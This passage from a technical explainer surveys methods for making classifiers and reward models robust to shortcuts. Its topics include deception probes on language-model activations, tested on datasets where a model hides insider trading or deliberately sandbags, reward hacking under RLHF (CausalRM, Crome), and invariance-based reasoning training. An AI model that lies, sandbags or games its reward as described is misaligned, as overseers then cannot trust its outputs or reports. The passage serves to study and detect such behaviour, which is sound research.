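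The perfect score on brackets is unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to break this correlation. The result for the characters is better evidence, but the researchers expect that other correlates remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the brackets test and two similar ones, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

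### Choosing components that transfer

A probe may fail on new data because the activations there lack the information, or because it learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, try to separate these explanations. Their training data comes from role-play scenarios in which a model has an opportunity to lie. They test on three other datasets:

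- **Insider Trading Report:** a model acting as a trader decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- **Insider Trading Confirm:** after hiding this, the model has to say whether it used any.
- **Sandbagging:** the model deliberately does badly on some tasks.

GPT-4o labelled the responses, and Yoo and Skapars removed the ambiguous ones. These made up 38% of the total, so the task is easier than real monitoring would be. The basic procedure has three steps:

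1. Average the layer-15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each response.
2. Rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, using the role-play data, and find the 100 principal components with the most variance.
3. Train a logistic regression on the role-play data, either on all the coordinates or on chosen components, and test it on the other datasets.

With all the coordinates, the AUROC was 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves, using only the 100 components, scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The 100 components therefore contained the information needed to classify these datasets, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over to them.

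Yoo and Skapars then searched for better components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset, refitting the weights on role-play data each time. The search stopped when no component raised the AUROC by more than 0.001. It chose an average of 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging, and reached an AUROC of 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging.

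They describe these scores as an upper bound because the search uses labels from the test dataset. The final score comes from examples the search didn't see, but those examples are from the same dataset, and anyone with labels from that dataset could train a probe on them directly. The bound is also not strict, since adding one component at a time can miss a better combination.

GPT-5-mini rated the components so that they could be chosen without test labels. For each component, it was given the eight role-play examples at each end, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs. One of these contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details.

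A probe on these 19 components scored 0.881 on Report, which closes 78% of the gap between the plain probe and the search. On Sandbagging it scored 0.662, which closes only 25% of the gap. Confirm is not very informative, because the plain probe already did well there. A probe on the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on Report and Sandbagging, so the gain isn't just from using fewer components.

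With the descriptions, the language model's general knowledge of deception takes the place of a second environment, and this knowledge can be wrong. For example, GPT-5-mini gave only 3 out of 10 to a component that contrasts medical leave with project updates, but the search chose that component for two of the test datasets.

These results all come from one layer of one model and one training dataset, which has only 59 honest examples. Yoo and Skapars also didn't remove the components while the model was running, so there is no causal evidence that the model uses them when it deceives.

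### Whitening

The search chose different components from those the role-play probe relied on. Ten of the probe's 15 most influential components are among the 12 with the most variance. Only three of the 35 choices the search made when run on the full test datasets are among those 12.

Linear probes tend to rely on high-variance directions, and Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Training usually penalizes the sum of the squared weights. For a change of one standard deviation to add 1 to the score, a direction with standard deviation 5 needs a weight of 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the penalty. A direction with standard deviation 1 needs a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the penalty, 25 times as much. Gradient descent has the same bias even without an explicit penalty if a linear rule can separate the training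 data perfectly.

Whitening removes this preference before training:

1. Subtract the mean activation.
2. Rotate the activations to their principal components, which are uncorrelated.
3. Divide each component by its standard deviation.

Standardization, which Yoo and Skapars use, only rescales each coordinate separately, so it leaves the correlations between coordinates intact. If 100 coordinates carry the same feature, each has variance 1 after standardization, but together they still form one direction with variance 100.

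In a simulation by Holstege and colleagues, the data contained a genuine feature and a spurious one that both predicted the label, plus many coordinates of noise. The spurious feature was five times as large and matched the label 90% of the time in training but 50% in the test. Ordinary training relied on the spurious feature and used the noise to memorize the training examples where that feature didn't match the label. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and still much better than without it when there were more.

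They also derive the weights that whitening produces when there are more noise coordinates than examples. In the simulation, the two features have noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the formula gives typical contributions to the score of 0.97 from the genuine feature and 0.02 from the spurious one. With a standard deviation of 1, the contributions would be 0.40 and 0.24. Whitening removes the advantage that a spurious feature gets from its size, but not the advantage it gets from its correlation with the label.

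On Waterbirds, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points over standardization. It also helped significantly on photographs of faces where hair colour is correlated with gender. On MNLI, the only text dataset, it made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need them to recognize contradictions.

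Whitening can hurt if the genuine feature has high variance and the shortcut has low variance. It can also amplify noise when the number of examples is close to the number of coordinates, because some directions then have almost no variance in the sample. Holstege and colleagues reduce this noise by adjusting the estimated variances before dividing by them. When they combined whitening with an existing method that removes suspect coordinates, worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell by 0.8 points.

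They didn't test whitening on deception probes, where data is much scarcer. MNLI provided about 206,000 training examples for 768-dimensional activations, whereas Yoo and Skapars had 231 usable role-play examples for 4,096-dimensional activations.

### Several datasets as environments

A researcher with several labelled datasets can treat each one as an environment. The simplest approach is to pool them, but this can create a new shortcut when class proportions differ between datasets. In Yoo and Skapars's data, 74% of the usable role-play responses are deceptive, compared with 24% in Insider Trading Report. A probe that only detects which dataset a response comes from would have an AUROC of 0.75 on the pooled data. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) avoids this shortcut in a probe for unsafe agent behaviour by giving each class in each benchmark the same total weight.

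The datasets must also differ in the right way, because adding topics may help little if the instructions and format stay the same. *Rift* shows that a probe can transfer between topics even though it may only be detecting a template. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice between training datasets with different kinds of fact explained only 2.5% of the variance in deception probes' performance.

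*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of datasets. Five contain definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, respectively. In a sixth, a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In a seventh, the prompt asks for statements from a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

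Probes trained on any one of the first five worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the last two. One probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, so some direction works for all of them. Training on one dataset can't single out that direction, because other directions predict the label just as well there. When Ying and colleagues removed the general directions, they found others that were accurate on one dataset and close to chance on the rest.

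Their result for pooled training comes from five-fold cross-validation, which holds out examples rather than whole datasets, so it doesn't show that the pooled probe would detect a new kind of lie. They warn that new kinds may escape even broadly trained detectors, but they also cite earlier work in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks.

Ying and colleagues can also predict almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer (R² = 0.98) from a measure of the similarity between its direction and that of a probe trained on the new dataset. This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. It helps explain failures, but it can't replace a test, because computing it requires a probe already trained on the new dataset's labels.

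A better test is to train on all but one dataset, test on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset. Datasets that share a template should be left out together. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design for writing style, training probes on ordinary responses and responses in four styles, such as pirate and poetic, and testing them on four other styles.

Tests of hallucination detectors on unseen datasets can give very different results. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every method it examined did no better than chance on new data. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.66 on unseen datasets.

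One can pool the datasets and also add a penalty when the probe behaves differently across them. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses IRMv1, V-REx and group DRO, three methods that one could apply to a probe. V-REx could penalize a good probe, because it penalizes differences in error between datasets, and some datasets are harder than others. For example, probes did worse on Sandbagging than on Confirm, even with each dataset's own labels. Group DRO reweights the datasets during training. At each step, it multiplies a dataset's weight by exp(η × error), where η controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

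There seems to be no published test of a truth or deception probe trained with such a penalty. Von Klinski and colleagues, Ying and colleagues, and Yoo and Skapars all train their probes with ordinary logistic regression. The closest evidence comes from Grunenwald and colleagues, who trained linear layers on a frozen text encoder with IRM, but they had tens of thousands of texts per environment and flipped some of the labels.

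Without that much data, the penalties may have no effect. Yoo and Skapars's four datasets contain 1,229 usable responses in total, so a linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost certainly fit all of them perfectly. Unless something limits the weights, the training error is then close to zero on every dataset, and so are the penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx, whichever features the probe uses. A fair test would need far more examples, fewer components, or penalties computed on examples that the probe hasn't fitted. Researchers would also have to choose the penalty's strength by leaving out one of the training datasets, without using the final test dataset.

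## Applying invariance to reward models, reasoning and answers

After pretraining, developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model to score the preferred answers higher, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

A reward model is usually a language model with one linear layer on top, which turns the activation at the last token into a score r. The standard formula for the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

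P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to 88%. Training maximizes the probability of the choices people actually made.

Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70% of the training pairs, perhaps because careful answers tend to be longer. A score that only measures length would be right 70% of the time. Flattery can become a shortcut in the same way if people tend to choose answers that agree with them. These shortcuts do more damage in a reward model than in a classifier, because RLHF trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. This can make answers longer without making them better, which researchers call reward hacking.

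### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the activation's information between two vectors. The first, with 128 numbers, should contain what makes an answer good, and the second, with 512, should contain everything else. The score depends only on the first. Their method, CausalRM, combines four kinds of loss:

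- **Preference:** the score from the first vector must predict people's choices.
- **Bottleneck:** each vector includes random noise, and a penalty on its distance from a standard Gaussian limits how much information it carries.
- **Reconstruction:** the two vectors together must reproduce the original activation.
- **Adversary:** another linear layer learns to predict people's choices from the second vector, while the rest of the model learns to make this prediction fail. Reversing the sign of the gradient between the two achieves both in one step.

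The adversary removes information about people's choices from the second vector, including shortcuts, which by definition predict those choices in the training data. If the longer answer wins 70% of the time, an adversary with access to length has a loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Length would be harmless in the second vector, but training therefore pushes it out, and reconstruction favours keeping it in the first. Only the bottleneck on the first vector counters this, and it removes length only if length adds little to the prediction.

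### What the identifiability theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues also prove that the reward-relevant factors are identifiable up to an invertible transformation. The theorem assumes that an invertible function mixes these factors with the spurious ones, that environments change only the spurious ones, and that the reward depends on the relevant factors in the same way everywhere. It has three further conditions:

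1. The environments vary enough. Any set of factor values that isn't defined by the relevant factors alone must have different probabilities in some two environments.
2. The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
3. The learned representation contains everything needed to predict the reward, and the true relevant factors contain nothing superfluous.

By the first condition, if the representation depended on a spurious factor, some set of its values would have different probabilities in two environments. The second condition rules this out, so the representation depends only on the relevant factors. The third condition ensures that it doesn't lose any of them.

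The training losses don't use environment labels, so they don't enforce the second condition. The theorem describes what a representation with these properties would achieve, but it doesn't show that CausalRM learns one.

The second condition is also doubtful in itself, because good answers may be more common in some environments than in others. Suppose 80% of a strong model's answers are correct, but only 40% of a weak model's. A representation that reveals correctness then has different distributions in the two environments, so it fails the condition. A worse feature can satisfy the condition if, for example, half of the strong model's correct answers are short and all of the weak model's are, because "correct and short" then applies to 40% of the answers in each environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) avoids this problem because it doesn't require matching distributions.

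The mathematics data of Yang and colleagues pairs each correct solution with an incorrect one, so half the solutions in every dataset are correct. Human comparisons of open-ended answers are not balanced in this way. RLHF also changes the balance, because it is meant to make good answers more common.

The first condition can't hold exactly when the spurious factors are continuous and there are finitely many environments, because some set of their values always has the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, in every environment. For example, suppose length is unrelated to quality and has a symmetric distribution with the same average in two environments, but twice the spread in one of them. Half the answers are longer than average in both environments, so a representation could include quality and whether the answer is longer than average, and still have the same distribution in both.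 The theorem excludes this case only by assumption. Restricting the encoder, as the theorems about polynomial mixing do, would exclude many of these sets.

### Accuracy, length and a fixed phrase

The experiments used reward models with 7 billion parameters. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods. GoalRM learns by contrasting preferred and rejected answers, and InfoRM has a bottleneck but only one vector. The first four columns show the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher. The last column shows the accuracy on new mathematics datasets of a language model trained with each reward model.

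| Reward model | Maths, similar data | Maths, new data | Dialogue, similar data | Dialogue, new data | Language model, new maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 71.1% | 60.7% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% | 89.6% |

CausalRM has the best average in every column, but GoalRM gives the language model most of the same improvement without separating spurious factors. InfoRM's collapse is a case of reward hacking, in which the language model often stopped giving a final answer in the required format. For dialogue on new datasets, another language model acting as judge preferred answers from the language model trained with CausalRM in 31.6% of comparisons and answers from the one trained with GoalRM in 17.8%. The rest were ties.

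To test for flattery, Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair contains the phrase, it is the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test, they added the phrase to 30% of both preferred and rejected answers. Accuracy on similar data fell by 11.4 percentage points for the standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. A fixed phrase is much easier to separate from quality than real flattery, which affects what an answer claims.

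They also removed parts of the method and repeated this test. Without either bottleneck penalty, accuracy was 46.0%, well below the standard reward model's 59.2%. This fits the worry that the adversary pushes shortcuts into the first vector. But with the penalties in place, adding the adversary raised accuracy from 67.3% to 70.6%, which that argument doesn't explain.

To measure the effect of length, they averaged the scores of correct mathematical solutions within groups of similar length. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 across groups, compared with 0.12 for ODIN, an earlier method designed to remove the effect of length. The result is correlational, since longer solutions may belong to harder problems.

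A more direct test changed only the final answer of a solution. Making a correct answer wrong lowered CausalRM's score 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the standard reward model. Making a wrong answer correct raised the score 86.6% of the time, compared with 63.7%. The second edit matters because the corrected answer no longer follows from the working, so a reward model that only checked whether the two agree would lower the score after both edits.

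### Training on counterfactual answers

Edited answers can also serve as training data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome. Instead of searching for spurious features, they ask a language model which qualities should matter for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. The method then works as follows:

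1. Have the language model rewrite an answer so that one of these qualities gets better or worse and as little else as possible changes.
2. Label the better version as preferred.
3. Take pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, attach them to an unrelated question, and label each pair a tie.
4. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on them together with the original data.

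The rewritten pairs alone aren't enough, because a clearer version may also be longer. Suppose the reward is a·clarity + b·length, with clarity counting only if the answer addresses the question. A pair in which both increase shows that the reward should rise but doesn't separate a from b. If the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, clarity no longer counts, so labeling them a tie forces b to be zero.

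This works only if length affects the reward in the same way for relevant and irrelevant answers. A reward model could instead give zero to every irrelevant answer and a·clarity + b·length to every relevant one. That satisfies all the tie labels for any b, so the length shortcut could remain for relevant answers, which are the ones that matter.

The rewrites may contain traces of the language model that wrote them. Crome partly protects against this by labelling a rewrite as preferred when it improves an answer and as rejected when it worsens one. If the two kinds are equally common, being a rewrite doesn't predict the label. The filtering in step 4 could make one kind more common than the other.

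Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improves average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by up to 5.4%, and accuracy in its safety category by up to 13.2%. Yang and colleagues don't compare CausalRM with Crome, so it isn't clear which works better. Crome depends on a language model to identify the right qualities and change them without changing anything else. CausalRM doesn't have this dependence, but its only information about which features should count comes from the preferences themselves.

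### The same logic in four subjects

Rewriting problems can also produce environments for reasoning. A student model that learns to calculate with prices may fail when the same calculation involves doses of medicine. Cheng et al. address this with Invariant Gradient Alignment (IGA), which compares how problems with the same logic but different stories would change the student's weights.

GPT-4.5 first extracted the logical structure of 50,000 problems, then wrote versions of each in mathematics, medicine, law and science, with worked solutions. After filtering, 39,000 sets of four remained. The student was LLaMA-2-7B, with its original weights frozen and a small trainable add-on. Each training step does the following:

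1. Compute the gradient separately for each of the four subjects.
2. For each weight, compute the mean g and the variance V of the four gradients.
3. Multiply g by exp(−τV), with τ = 0.5.
4. Convert the result into an update for the add-on.

Suppose one weight has gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 3, −1, 3 and −1. Both sets average 1, so ordinary training changes the two weights equally. The second weight's gradients have a variance of 4, so IGA multiplies its average gradient by exp(−2), or about 0.14.

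Gradients can also differ for good reasons, since medicine and law require different knowledge, and IGA suppresses those differences too. It would not suppress a habit in GPT-4.5's writing that appears in all four versions, because the habit would produce similar gradients in each.

Cheng et al. compared IGA with eight baselines on four reasoning benchmarks. Pareto-GS, the strongest baseline, looks for an update that suits all four subjects. Averaged over the benchmarks, the results were:

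| Method | Similar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.1% | 63.8% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 66.7% |
| V-REx | 75.4% | 67.3% |
| Pareto-GS | 77.2% | 71.2% |
| IGA | 81.0% | 77.0% |

On three of the benchmarks, they also tested variants on new data:

| Variant | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 78.8% |
| No reduction for disagreement | 74.6% |
| Groups of unrelated problems | 73.0% |
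| One subject only | 66.2% |
| Ordinary training | 65.5% |

Grouping unrelated problems worked worse than leaving out step 3. This supports the idea behind IGA, because disagreement between unrelated problems is weak evidence of shortcuts.

But step 3 accounts for only about 4 of the 13 points gained over ordinary training. The other 9 are hard to explain, because Cheng et al. describe the ordinary baseline as using the same four-subject data, and ordinary training already averages the gradients from the four subjects.

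The new data may not be entirely new either. For one benchmark, Cheng et al. withheld law and biology from training, yet the rewritten problems include both. In another variant, they let versions of the same original problem appear in both the training and test data, and average accuracy rose to 89.1%, above GPT-4.5's 86.5%. Anyone who builds environments by rewriting problems should therefore keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the split.

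Another problem with the published algorithm is that it doesn't rescale the gradients before computing the factor exp(−τV), which depends on their scale. A weight matrix here has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so if each subject's gradient has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.0002. The factor then differs from 1 by less than a ten-millionth and has practically no effect.

Step 4 is also ambiguous. The add-on is a product of two thin matrices, and IGA factors the gradient of the product to get an update for each. In a simple case, the matrices are just two numbers, a = b = 1, and the error rises with their product at a slope of 4. The published rule allows factoring 4 as 2 × 2, which lowers both numbers and reduces the error, or as (−2) × (−2), which raises both and increases the error. The code may resolve these problems in ways the paper doesn't describe, but the results need independent replication.

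Cheng et al. also measured how much the student's activations differ between versions of the same problem. The total variance was 0.031 for IGA, 0.089 for Pareto-GS and 0.142 for ordinary training. The variance depends on scale too, since halving every activation would divide it by four without removing any information about the subject.

### One question in several contexts

It's also possible to look for invariance without any training, by comparing a finished model's answers. Lopez-Paz proposes the following procedure:

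1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning if available.
3. Give it all the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
4. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the question and the shared answer.

*Context Is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2024), which Lopez-Paz co-wrote, introduced the idea of treating a context as an environment. A context can be a persona, an academic discipline, a framing of the question or a language. Lopez-Paz's procedure also has the model propose the contexts itself and extract what the answers it gives in them share. In his example, the model considers a patient's symptoms as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist.

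Self-consistency instead samples many answers in the same context and takes a majority vote. This reduces random variation but not errors caused by the context. Suppose the wording of a question leads the model to a wrong answer 70% of the time. A majority of 25 independent samples is then wrong 98% of the time, and taking more samples increases that rate. Rewording the question could reveal that the answer depends on the wording.

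The shared answer need not be the most likely one in any context. Each specialist might rank a different diagnosis first but the same one second. A vote on first choices would be a three-way tie, whereas the procedure would return the shared second choice. Lopez-Paz says the model should abstain if the answers have nothing in common.

Lopez-Paz also expects written reasoning to supply the information he found missing from labels. If a model writes that it sees water and therefore assumes the bird is a waterbird, its reasoning reveals the shortcut, which the label "waterbird" alone would not. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

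Lopez-Paz sketches the procedure and reports no experiment. A fair test would compare it with self-consistency using the same number of samples, on both misleadingly worded and ordinary questions. It would also have to check the third step, because the model extracts the shared answer by generating likely text and may miss an agreement or invent one.

Using too many contexts can leave an empty answer. If each context preserves a correct detail with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the detail remains after five contexts 59% of the time, but after twenty only 12% of the time. The choice of contexts also matters, as it does with training environments. The legal driving age differs between countries, so comparing answers for several countries would discard the age even if every answer were correct.

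Lopez-Paz also points out that the contexts of a single model aren't independent sources. Comparing answers across them can expose errors caused by a question's framing, but not errors repeated throughout the model's training data. If that data said often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model might give the same wrong answer whether prompted to respond as a historian, a geographer or a travel agent. Fine-tuning on the shared answer would then reinforce the error. To detect it, he suggests comparing different models, retrieving outside documents or running experiments in the world.
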